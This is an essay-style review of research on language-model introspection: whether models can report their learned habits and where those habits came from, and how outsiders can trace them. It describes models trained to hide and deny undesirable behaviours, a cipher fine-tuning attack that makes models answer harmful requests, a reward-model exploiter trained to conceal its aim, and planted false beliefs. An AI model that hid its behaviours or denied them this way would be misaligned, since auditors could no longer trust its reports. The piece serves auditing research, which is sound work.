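Plunkett and colleagues improved one model's reports by training it on correct ones. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this idea to many models at once. They made several hundred versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, each with its own LoRA adapter and a known habit. One version always chose the cheapest home, and another mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject.

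They then trained one further LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, to work with all of these versions. During this training, the model used the combined weights

original weights + habit adapter + introspection adapter

and only the introspection adapter could change. The researchers asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and trained the introspection adapter to produce a first-person description of the habit. The questions did not identify the habit, so the only way to give each version the right description was to use whatever its habit adapter had changed. In a second stage, the researchers trained the introspection adapter to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones that it had produced itself.

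The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden undesirable behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. Their makers had also trained them to deny these behaviours. A separate AI agent investigated each model using one tool and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

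Both results are impressive for models trained to deny what they do, but the standard for success is fairly low, since one correct description among many is enough. Shenoy and colleagues also report a high rate of false positives, in which the adapter produces descriptions of habits used in training for a model that lacks them. A developer who does not already know the answer has to pick out the true description from the false ones, and even a true description of a behaviour may not identify its cause.

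Shenoy and colleagues believe that the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have. In a smaller Qwen model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full introspection adapter. An adapter that small could hardly store descriptions of hundreds of habits, so most of the information must come from the model itself. This doesn't settle whether the model knew about its habit in any richer sense, because an adapter that only turns an existing direction into words would also fit the deflationary reading.

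In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tested introspection adapters on changes that the models' developers may not have intended. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each had become safer or riskier than the original. They then trained adapters to report the change in each of several categories, such as fraud or violence.

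Without an adapter, the Qwen models in the test set correctly said whether they had become safer, riskier or neither only 12.9% of the time, well below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. A standard introspection adapter raised this to 71.6%, and a new design that handles the effects of fine-tuning separately reached 72.6%. But always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6%, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, scored 66.4%.

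When both the models and the safety categories were new, the standard adapter did slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer for Qwen, and clearly worse for Gemma. The new design beat that baseline for both models, but by less than one percentage point for Gemma. The adapters had a clearer advantage in describing in writing how a model's answers had changed, which the probe could not do. Models with these adapters therefore seem able to report unintended changes to some extent, but much less reliably than the 71.6% figure alone suggests.

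### Answers that would fit any assistant

When users and developers ask a model about itself, they mostly ask about ordinary habits, such as whether it gives in to pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such self-descriptions in nine evaluations with twelve model versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, from six laboratories. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of many academic subjects when a user objected, then asked the model to predict these rates. A good prediction would identify the subjects in which the model gave in more often.

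They also asked the models to make the same predictions about capable AI agents in general, and compared each model's behaviour with other models' predictions about themselves. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the tested model's behaviour.

| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
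|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Direct self-reports barely predicted the models' behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did no better when they predicted their own behaviour than when they predicted that of AI agents in general. The +0.24 therefore seems to reflect an understanding of the questions and of how AI assistants tend to respond. The other models' average measured behaviour was a much better predictor, at +0.53, and did not require asking the model anything.

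The models also made no special use of their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed them how they had behaved under other conditions, the correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28.

In the evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description of the situation consistently predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points. This made their answers about themselves more flattering but no more accurate. The three most advanced models' self-reports were not clearly better than those of the smaller models, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

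Blandfort and Pawar found that how much models differ from one another depends on the evaluation. When they measured how well models answered questions in different subjects, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, which left little individual behaviour for a self-report to describe. On tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, the figure was as high as 97%, but direct self-reports still correlated with behaviour at no more than +0.08, so similarity between models can't explain the weak result there. When models were shown the exact questions, their predictions about themselves did add a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models, although Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could still come from reading the questions well.

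### Why new preferences are easier to report

The .54 from the fictional agents and the +0.04 from ordinary habits come from different tests, so both can be right. Macbeth's weights were random, so general knowledge about buyers or AI assistants could not have produced accurate reports. The original models' near-zero correlations provided much the same check as Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general. The trained models passed that check, but the deployed models did not pass it for their ordinary habits.

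A model could describe its ordinary preferences fairly well from general knowledge of what a typical model prefers, because models share so many preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the preferences of 20 leading models by making them carry out the tasks they chose, and found that all of them had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. Correct answers would therefore be poor evidence that a model knew anything about itself in particular.

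The preferences in the two tests also differ in scope. Macbeth's preference for high ceilings affects every condo choice the model makes for him, so the model has to represent it each time. A tendency to give in to objections on 30% of chemistry questions is a pattern across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model contains such a rate, so the model would have nothing to base a self-report on.

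This difference may also explain why the misaligned GPT-4.1 models could rate themselves fairly accurately. They only had to detect that their behaviour had become much worse overall, not where or how often they behaved badly. Models might make such coarse judgements accurately and still be unable to say on which subjects they give in to pressure.

Shenoy and colleagues compared new and established tendencies more directly by testing an introspection adapter on two of the AuditBench behaviours. When a model acquired the behaviour after the adapter's training, 22% and 26% of the adapter's answers described it correctly. When the behaviour was already part of the original model, the rates were 8% and 10%. Two behaviours are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that adapters work better on recent changes than on established tendencies.

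Training models to describe their ordinary habits is also harder because the training can change those habits. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models improved at the particular predictions they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new descriptions partly matched their old behaviour.

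Any single figure for how well a model knows its preferences also depends partly on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models state in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two agreed much better when the models could give a neutral answer about their values, because this removed comparisons in which they had no clear preference. When the models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the agreement fell to about zero or below.

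### What patients and models base their answers on

The Korsakoff's patients could say which of the two photographed men they liked better. This evidence has the same weakness as the wolf-trained student's answer, because the experimenters used those same statements to measure the preference. It is still natural to credit the patients with knowing their preferences, since a person who reacts warmly to a face can usually report that reaction. They presumably relied on how they felt while looking at the photographs, as they could recall almost nothing else.

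The patients also said that the good man was nicer. The same warm reaction could have produced this judgement, much as a single direction in a model can favour both a gamble and the word "risk". The deflationary reading therefore has a human parallel, since a patient can report his preference correctly without examining it, as long as the preference influences what he says.

The reports about Macbeth's tastes need a different basis. The models were shown a pair of condos, but a reaction to one pair would show only which condo was better, and the researchers asked for five separate weights. To answer accurately, a model had to draw on something more general it had stored about what Macbeth wants. In this respect, the model is more like a person who knows facts about someone's tastes than like a patient reacting to a face. To test a patient similarly, experimenters would have to put the photographs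 away and ask what kind of man he prefers.

A stranger who had not heard the biographies could not have worked out from general knowledge which man the patients had learned to like. Macbeth's random weights would be just as impossible to work out that way. But a stranger could use general knowledge to arrive at a deployed model's prediction that it will stand by a correct answer. That prediction is more like what a person might say if he knew how people generally behave and assumed that he behaves a little better.

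## Can a model say where a preference came from?

A model that learned Macbeth's taste in condos from 50 of his choices can describe that taste fairly accurately without knowing that it came from those choices. Testing whether a model knows a preference therefore can't settle whether it knows the source. No one seems to have published an experiment in which they fine-tuned a model to have a preference, then asked it to name the data responsible or to pick that data out from similar data it had never seen. Whether a model could do either is an open question, and the closest evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

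### Habits described without their causes

Introspection adapters, add-ons that make fine-tuned models describe their habits, have twice left out something close to a cause. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues copied an attack on commercial fine-tuning services by training nine models to accept harmful requests written in cipher and answer in cipher, while behaving normally in plain text. They then attached the adapter, asked general questions about the model's behaviour and used software to condense the answers into five guesses. One of the five was right 57.8% of the time, and seven of the nine models produced a right guess at least once. The correct guesses covered the attack's effect, that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but left out the cipher.

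Shenoy and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the names of the ciphers appeared only in the users' messages, which the models never learned to produce. That explains why no description named a cipher. But the models had also learned to reply in cipher, and a description of their habits could have mentioned it.

The other test used a model that exploits a reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of a human judge. The model's developers had taught it dozens of habits that take advantage of the program's biases and had trained it to conceal that it was aiming for high scores. Across 100 general questions, the adapter drew out 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without it. The model's answers never mentioned that it was aiming for high scores. That aim is not a training source, but it was the only fact here that would have explained all 16 habits.

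The results show that a developer can get an accurate description of a habit without learning what produced it. They don't show that models lack source knowledge, because the adapter was trained to describe one behaviour for each model and never to say what data a behaviour came from. The second model had also been trained to keep its objective secret.

### Models that learned to cite their training data

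Models can learn to cite their sources if the training documents are labelled. For *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues wrote 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people and gave each document a label made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a small model, TinyLlama, on the documents with the label repeated after every sentence. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the right label.

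When the model correctly answered a question about the other half, its first choice of label was also correct 47.3% of the time. The software allowed only existing labels, but a random guess among 100,000 would almost never be right. The surnames may have helped, since a question about Lora Johnston suggests a label containing "joh". But the model still scored 39.8% when the labels were random eight-digit numbers.

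The label's position mattered a great deal. When the label appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model cited poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the label to the whole document and not to each fact. It cited much better when it recited the rest of the document before giving the label.

Citing real documents is harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, with titles as labels. When they just put the title at the end of each text, 2.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's citations for science questions were correct. Adding training examples that restated the facts in many ways and linked them to their titles in both directions raised this to 32.6%. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0 out of 100 for answer accuracy on the science questions and zero for its citations. It was at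 some disadvantage because the researchers could not restrict its citations to real titles, as they did for the other models.

Huang and colleagues also found that models recognise a document more easily than they trace an answer back to it. On a set of fictional documents, their best model gave the right title 95.2% of the time when it was given the full text, but only 54.2% when it was given just a question and its own answer. Repeating the documents more often in ordinary training raised another model's score on the first task from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its score on the second fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. A model can therefore get much better at recognising its training documents without getting better at identifying which one led to an answer.

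A developer tracing a preference may need only the name of the dataset it came from. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about eight billion weights on five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about safety. Each example appeared both in its ordinary form and with a trigger at the start and a tag for its dataset at the end. When the researchers put the trigger before a new question, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

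A separate small classifier that sorted the answers into datasets did slightly better than the models, at 98% to 99%, so the models' high accuracy may not reflect source knowledge. The datasets were so different that an answer's subject and style usually revealed its origin. Mo and colleagues therefore made the models reply with a single letter, which gives an outside classifier almost no information. The models still named the dataset reliably, so they can't have depended on the wording of the answer. However, they could still see the question, and its topic is a strong clue.

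None of these experiments taught the model a preference. A developer could put such a tag after every number list that made Qwen favour cats, then use the trigger before asking for its favourite animal. The tag might appear, because the same training had instilled both the preference and the tag, or the model might give the tag only when it saw numbers. Nobody seems to have tried this, although it would cost little.

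Labels also have to be present during training, so they can't reveal the sources of a finished model's preferences. Still, the successes matter for the comparison with amnesia because they show that a language model can store where a fact came from and report it later. If an ordinary model can't report its sources, that may be because nothing in its training required it to store them.

### Warnings that had little effect

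When a model learns a claim from a text, it does not automatically link that claim to information about the text's origin. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. In one version, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic text intended to make a model believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When the researchers showed the models these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were not.

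Slocum and colleagues also told trained models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and asked them to answer according to what they really believed. This reduced belief in the false claims only slightly. A model that could distinguish what it had recently learned from its older knowledge would have had good reason to reject the recent claims. The result is therefore some evidence that models cannot easily identify the sources of their beliefs. It is not conclusive, because the models were not asked which belief was new, and a model might know which one was new and still think it was true.

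Models can connect some information they learned separately. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which replies only in German, could use those descriptions to draw inferences about examples of behaviour. A model that links German replies to Pangolin has recalled something relevant from its training, but it may still be unable to identify fine-tuning as the source.

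### The document behind Claude's character

The best-known case of a model reproducing material that shaped its character involves Claude Opus 4.5. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked the model for its system message, and the answer included a section called "soul_overview". According to Weiss's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), he had the model produce the response ten times and saw no differences except one missing parenthesis. An invented text would normally vary much more between attempts.

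Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that "we did train Claude on it" (WinBuzzer, *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character*, 2025). According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*, she added that such extracts were largely faithful but not always accurate. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution, which Willison put at more than 35,000 tokens (*Claude’s new constitution*, 2026).

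Askell's confirmation is important because reproducing a text does not prove that a model trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers trained a new model from scratch without the passages that an earlier model could complete word for word. The new model could still complete 40% of them.

Claude's case is therefore good evidence that a model can recall a document that developers used to shape its character, but much weaker evidence that it knows where the text came from. Claude presented the text as part of its system message, as if Anthropic had placed it before that conversation, but it came from training. Schacter's patients could similarly give a fact correctly and be wrong about who had told them. But Weiss had asked for the system message, so the question suggested the wrong source.

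Even if Claude had recited the document and correctly said that it was trained on it, Claude might still not know whether the document had caused any particular preference. If a user asked why it favours frank answers, Claude could quote a relevant passage about honesty, but the preference might equally have come from people rating its answers, or from the enormous amount of human writing that praises honesty. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a version of the model without the passage and see whether the preference remained. Neither a model nor a person in its position could learn the result of that experiment by remembering the passage.

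The constitution and the story of its discovery are now public, so a newer model could name the document from news coverage, without remembering anything of its own training. Opus 4.5 produced the text before Anthropic had published it, so news coverage can't explain that case.

### Answers that any assistant could give

An assistant that says it learned its preferences from human feedback is usually right. But nearly every assistant could truthfully say the same, and its training data probably contains many descriptions of how companies train assistants. The answer shows general knowledge about AI but doesn't identify anything specific to that model's training.

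Developers also train models in what to say about themselves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which traces models' statements about their own consciousness to their training data, argues that when a model has been trained to deny being conscious, its denial is not evidence about whether it is conscious. The same reasoning applies to a trained statement about where a model's opinions come from. The study also gave models tasks without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from an assistant's. Most of the trained self-descriptions then did not appear, which suggests that they belong to the assistant role rather than come from the model examining itself.

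Questions about how a model differs from others would be harder to answer from general knowledge. In one of their training sets, Blandfort and Pawar asked how much more or less often a model would answer "yes" than a typical model. Researchers could ask about sources in the same way, by asking how a model's fine-tuning differed from that of other versions of the same model, and no single standard answer could be right for all the versions.

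A model can also do well on a test of sources by rereading. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to classify a word as their own or as coming from outside. When they had read the outside word correctly, they identified its source with an estimated accuracy above 90%. But the trials were easiest when the word was still in the model's input. A fine-tuned model's training examples are no longer in its input, so it can't reread them.

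When models have no source to give, they may invent one, as LLaMA-2 did when Berberette and colleagues asked it for a citation. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots invented as many as 86% and 91% of the references they gave. Those chatbots are now old, but a specific and plausible answer about a source still needs checking against the developer's records.

### A fair test

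Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of invented sources. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed models a real passage from a book beside three paraphrases and asked which was the original. They put each set in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain answer letters. ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 were right 72% to 73% of the time on older books. Guessing would give 25%, and ten human volunteers scored 34%.

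Famous books are easier to identify as training data than fine-tuning examples, because people quote them all over the internet, while a fine-tuning example may appear only a few times. The method in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) also achieved only modest scores on single passages, which give a weaker signal than whole books. A test of fine-tuning data would therefore need hundreds of questions.

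The test should cover one preference a model learned from readable text and one it learned subliminally. For the first, researchers could generate thousands of short accounts of an invented man's good deeds. For the second, they could use number lists generated by a teacher model instructed to love cats. In each case, they would train the model on a randomly chosen half of the samples and keep the rest in reserve. They would then repeatedly show the model one training sample and three reserve samples, and ask which one it had trained on.

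Choosing the reserve samples at random makes them just as favourable to the man, or as typical of the teacher, as the real ones. Otherwise, a model could pick whichever sample best suited its new preference. Slocum and colleagues found that their trained models rated their training documents as more realistic than the original model did, and agreeing with the documents might have been enough to cause that. With random selection, any strategy that doesn't depend on the training should score about 25%. Over 400 questions, a guessing model would score between about 21% and 29% in 95 out of 100 such tests.

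Two other models should take the same test. One is the original model, before fine-tuning. The other is fine-tuned on different samples from the same teacher or writer, so it has the same preference but has never seen the correct answers. Both should score about 25%. If either does clearly better, the real samples differ from the wrong answers in a way that a model can detect without having trained on them, perhaps because a filter removed odd examples from only one group.

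A model could recognise the samples without knowing how they had changed it, so the test needs a second part. Researchers could train two models to love cats, each on both number lists and word lists. For the first model, a teacher model instructed to love cats would write the number lists, and the same teacher without that instruction would write the word lists. For the second model, the researchers would swap the two kinds of list. They would then ask each model which kind had made it favour cats.

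This arrangement prevents general knowledge from helping. Suppose both models answer "number lists" with probability q, whatever their training. The first is right with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so their average is

(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 50%

The same design would work for the invented man. One model would be trained on news reports that praise him and letters that mention him neutrally, and the other on neutral news reports and letters that praise him. The question should name only the formats, because a model that saw the texts could choose the one containing praise. Researchers would first have to check that both models in each pair had acquired the preference, since subliminal learning often fails.

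The table shows how to read the results if the control models score at chance.

| Recognises its training samples | Identifies the data that caused the preference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No (about 25%) | No (about 50%) | The model shows no source knowledge |
| Yes | No | It recognises the data but does not connect it with the preference |
| No | Yes | It knows what kind of data was responsible but does not recognise examples |
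| Yes | Yes | It knows both what it trained on and what the training did |

The two preferences might well give different results. If a model succeeded with the news reports but failed with the number lists, it would probably need to understand a text to link that text to a preference. Success with the number lists would be more striking, because the model would have to be using some trace that training left.

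A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might contain information that the questions did not draw out. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to the real and reserve samples would show whether its weights held a trace of the real ones that it could not use in its answers. Researchers should also use the same system prompt as in training, in case the preference depends on it.

The counterpart to the healthy control group could be a model that received the same data with a source label on every example, as in Mo and colleagues' work, and practised reporting the labels. If that model passed and the ordinary one failed, the questions could not simply have been too hard. The most likely explanation would then be that ordinary fine-tuning had given the model a preference but no reportable knowledge of its source.

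## Can outsiders recover the source by inspecting the model?

Even if a model cannot report where a preference came from, someone else may be able to find traces of the training in its weights. Developers normally keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. An inspector can run the same text through both versions, and any difference between them must come from the fine-tuning.

### Comparing the model before and after

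Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this comparison into a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which does not use the training data. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both versions of a model and recorded the activations at the first five tokens of each text, in the middle layer. For each of the five positions, they calculated

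average difference = average over all texts of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

The averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose a model had only two activations, and fine-tuning changed them by (0.5, 0.1) on one text and by (0.5, −0.1) on another. The average is (0.5, 0), which keeps only the change common to both. Since the web texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, their average shows what fine-tuning added to the model's processing of almost any text.

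A real average difference is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it has to be translated into text. The researchers used a technique called Patchscope to get single words. They gave the model a prompt made of repeated pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They replaced the activations at the question mark with the average difference and recorded the most probable next tokens. They got whole sentences by using the difference as a steering vector while the model answered unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. In a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and the request for a joke produced something like the start of a recipe.

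*Diff Mining* describes a related method that compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. This method also reveals words characteristic of the fine-tuning, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

Minder and colleagues tested their method on 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on bad advice that made them broadly misaligned, and six to play a guessing game about a secret word. The last was a Qwen model that showed a preference for cats after training on number lists. GPT-5 investigated each model and described what it had been fine-tuned to do, and another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

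| What the investigator had | Broad objective right (grade 2 or more) | Many details right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts only | 82% | 24% |
| Readouts and up to 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 questions, no readouts | 39% | 1% |

The readouts therefore made the investigator more than twice as successful at identifying the broad objective and, by Minder and colleagues' count, over 30 times better at identifying details. The first gain is more convincing. One per cent of 33 models is less than one model, so that figure presumably counts single attempts, with five per model. The ratio of 30 would then be based on about two successes. Even with the readouts, the investigator missed most of the details in 70% of the models.

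### The cats appear, but not the numbers

The cat-loving model is the most informative case because its preference and its training data have different subjects. In the example Minder and colleagues print, the arrow from the prompt's own pattern was the most probable token, at 0.953. The word "cat" came fifth, at about 0.01 at most, and "tiger" and "kitty" came ninth and tenth. These probabilities are low, but there is no reason for three words for cats to rank so high unless the fine-tuning put them there. When asked for a joke, the steered model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

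The example shows no sign of number lists. It includes only six of the top ten tokens, so a number could be among the other four, but the investigator did not mention numbers either. The investigator concluded that the model had been "Finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content" and received the top grade of 5, because the grade depended on identifying the preference the model had learned. The answer was wrong about the training data, which did not mention cats or other pets.

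The investigator had recovered the trait and guessed the source from it. This approach would have worked for most of the other models. A model that recommends risky investments was probably trained on risky financial advice, and the investigator correctly guessed that. Success with such models therefore doesn't show that the readouts contain information about the source separate from the trait.

Steering did reveal something about the form of the training data in other models. It made models trained on documents write text resembling those documents, and Minder and colleagues measured the resemblance. They left the cat model out of this measurement because its training data consisted only of numbers. A similar test could check whether steering ever makes the cat model write number lists in reply to ordinary requests.

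Inspection does not always reveal even the trait itself. Hadley and Gultepe trained students on lists from teachers that either had a system prompt about their favourite animal or had a steering vector for the animal added to their activations. They then translated the average change in the students into words. For students of steered teachers, this produced clear results such as "Cats" and "CAT". It produced mostly unrelated words, such as "loneliness" and "Question", for students of prompted teachers, although they had acquired the preference too. Minder and colleagues could read the trait in their cat model, whose teacher was also prompted, but they used a different model and translation method, and tested only one subliminally trained model.

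The number 648 appeared beside "Eagles" and "eagle" in one of Hadley and Gultepe's readouts. However, they measured the change while the model was processing number lists, so the number may reflect the test text rather than the lists used in training.

Their comparison of the two kinds of teacher gives better evidence that a student can retain something about its source. In students of steered teachers, the change matched the teacher's steering vector most closely at the layer where the researchers had added the vector to the teacher. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak. Two students that both love cats can therefore differ internally in a way that reflects how their teachers came to favour cats. But an inspector would need the teacher's steering vector to make this comparison, and anyone who has that vector already knows a good deal about the source.

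### Why the traces fade

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by always favouring cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they reset the activations' component along the average difference to its value before fine-tuning. The altered models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the constant bias had made those predictions worse.

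More varied training should then leave a weaker trace, and it did when researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even one web text for every ten documents made the traces much less readable. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. The added text also weakened Llama's belief in the false facts, but it affected Qwen's and Gemma's much less. A model can therefore keep most of what it learned from a set of documents after their readable trace has largely gone.

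Mixing worked less well with the misaligned models. When the researchers added unrelated chats to the bad advice, the misalignment and some of the trace remained. They did not try mixing with the cat-loving model, so it is unclear whether mentions of cats would disappear from the readout before they disappeared from the model's answers.

Developers train commercial chatbots on far more varied material than any of these mixtures. When Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after the general training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, they found little or no readable trace. Inspection is therefore most likely to succeed with a narrowly fine-tuned model, for example one trained on a single company's documents. If a widely used assistant prefers one political party or brand, the method may well find nothing, but that would not show that the preference is absent or has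 no identifiable source.

### A trace without words

Outsiders may still be able to identify the source of a trace that no longer translates into words. In *The Illusion of Expertise*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after models that process both images and text were fine-tuned to specialise in biomedicine, food or images of the Earth taken from above. The average difference was about as large when the researchers replaced the images with blank ones or random noise, so most of it did not depend on what the images showed.

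Zeng and colleagues then tried to identify the domain from the difference alone. They had 12 traces, one for each combination of three domains and four random seeds. A simple classifier assigned each trace to the domain whose average trace, calculated from the other seeds, was closest in direction. It was right all 12 times, while guessing would be right about four times. A method that used the words the trace made more probable was never right, and a combination of the two methods was right 58% of the time.

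This may explain why Minder and colleagues found almost no relevant words in Qwen models specialised in the same three domains. It may also help explain an apparent conflict about mixing. When Zeng and colleagues replaced half of the biomedical data with general material, the trace shrank by only 5%. But they measured the size of the change, while Minder and colleagues measured how well it translated into words and sentences. Mixing could make the change much harder to read while leaving it almost as large.

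The classifier earned its perfect score by choosing among three known domains, and it could not have named a fourth. If the four seeds varied only the test inputs, not the training, it was also recognising the same three models each time, which is much easier than recognising a new model trained on similar data. A developer can suppress the trace, too. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty during training that discouraged any average shift in one layer, which made the trace there 20 to 64 times smaller and hardly changed the biomedical model's performance on biomedical questions.

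Still, matching traces is a more promising way to find a source than translating them, because it does not rely on the source resembling the preference. An inspector who found an unexplained love of cats could fine-tune copies of the original model, some on stories about cats and others on number lists from a cat-loving teacher model, and see which changed in the same way as the suspect model. To check that the match reflected the kind of data rather than the preference, the inspector should also train copies to love owls, some from stories and others from number lists. If the number-trained owl copies resembled the number-trained cat copies more than they resembled the story-trained owl copies, the trace would contain information about the source separate from the preference.

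### When the source is known and the trait is not

Egan and colleagues work on the reverse problem. They assume that a developer has several datasets written by one teacher and suspects that the teacher has an unwanted trait, but does not know what it is. Their method, STIFLE, trains a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and compares the resulting changes in the weights.

The method relies on the trait being equally present in everything the teacher writes, while the skills the student needs vary from task to task. Suppose that four datasets move the student along a trait direction by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and along a skill direction by 2, 2, 6 and 6. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so a plain average would point mostly towards the skill. The variance, a measure of how much the movements differ between datasets, is 0.01 for the trait and 4 for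 the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives

trait: 1 / 0.01 = 100
skill: 4 / 4 = 1

and the trait now dominates. Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent than any skill, if the two vary independently, and if the parts peculiar to each dataset cancel out.

The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of data, including number lists, names, computer code and news summaries. For each test, they calculated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to the student trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount of this direction eliminated the animal preference and left the student's performance on its task about the same. When they moved the weights several times further along the same line, the student began to mention the animal in answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" An inspector could therefore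 discover the animal without asking about animals.

The method always produces some direction, even when the teacher has no trait, so someone has to interpret the altered model's answers. The tests also used only one model, small adapters, and the same teacher prompt for every dataset.

STIFLE finds a trait by cancelling out the differences between datasets, which are what an inspector would need to tell number lists from news summaries. It can still help establish a source. If students trained on ten different kinds of data all develop a preference for owls, the most likely cause is the teacher that generated the data. But the inspector can conclude this only by knowing from the developer's records that one teacher generated all ten datasets.

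### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of methods applied after training as finding the part of the training data to which the output's probability is most sensitive.

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. For the cat-preferring model described at the start, this would take 10,000 training runs, one for each number list, and would probably reveal nothing. Training raised the share of answers naming the cat by about 30 percentage points, so if every list contributed equally, each would account for about 0.003 points. With 5,000 sampled answers, chance would move the share by about 0.7 points, more than 200 times as much.

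A cheaper approach uses gradients to estimate what would have happened:

estimated contribution = sum over all weights of (effect of the weight on the output × change the example made to the weight)

The two-weight model that illustrated subliminal learning shows how this works. Training on the unrelated input (1, 2) changed the weights by 0.1 and 0.2. The answer to the trait question, (1, 0), depends only on the first weight, so the estimated contribution is 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is exactly how much the answer rose. In a large model the result is only approximate, because the effect of each weight keeps changing during training. With seven billion weights and 10,000 lists, the calculation also requires 70 trillion multiplications for a single output, although restricting it to a small adapter greatly reduces that number.

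Someone who only wants to know which dataset was responsible can retrain the model with one dataset left out at a time. For a model trained on number lists, recipes and customer chats, three more training runs would usually identify the source. They would fail if two of the datasets could each have produced the preference alone, because removing either one would then change little. Many developers can afford to repeat a fine-tuning run three times, but not the original training of a large model.

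All these methods need the training data. Attribution ranks only the examples it is given, so if someone has deleted the number lists, it will still put one of the remaining recipes or chats first. Pang and colleagues describe attribution after training as inherently probabilistic. They say that markers placed in the data beforehand give more explicit answers but require developers to plan ahead. The dataset tags that Mo and colleagues taught their models to report are markers of this kind.

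### Why the right answer may not explain anything

Hadley and Gultepe point out that even if attribution worked perfectly and identified the number lists as the cause of the preference for cats, the relation between the data and the behaviour would remain unclear. A developer who traced a model's risky investment tips to a file of risky financial advice could read the file and see the connection, but one who traced a preference for cats to a file of three-digit numbers might reasonably suspect a mistake in the attribution.

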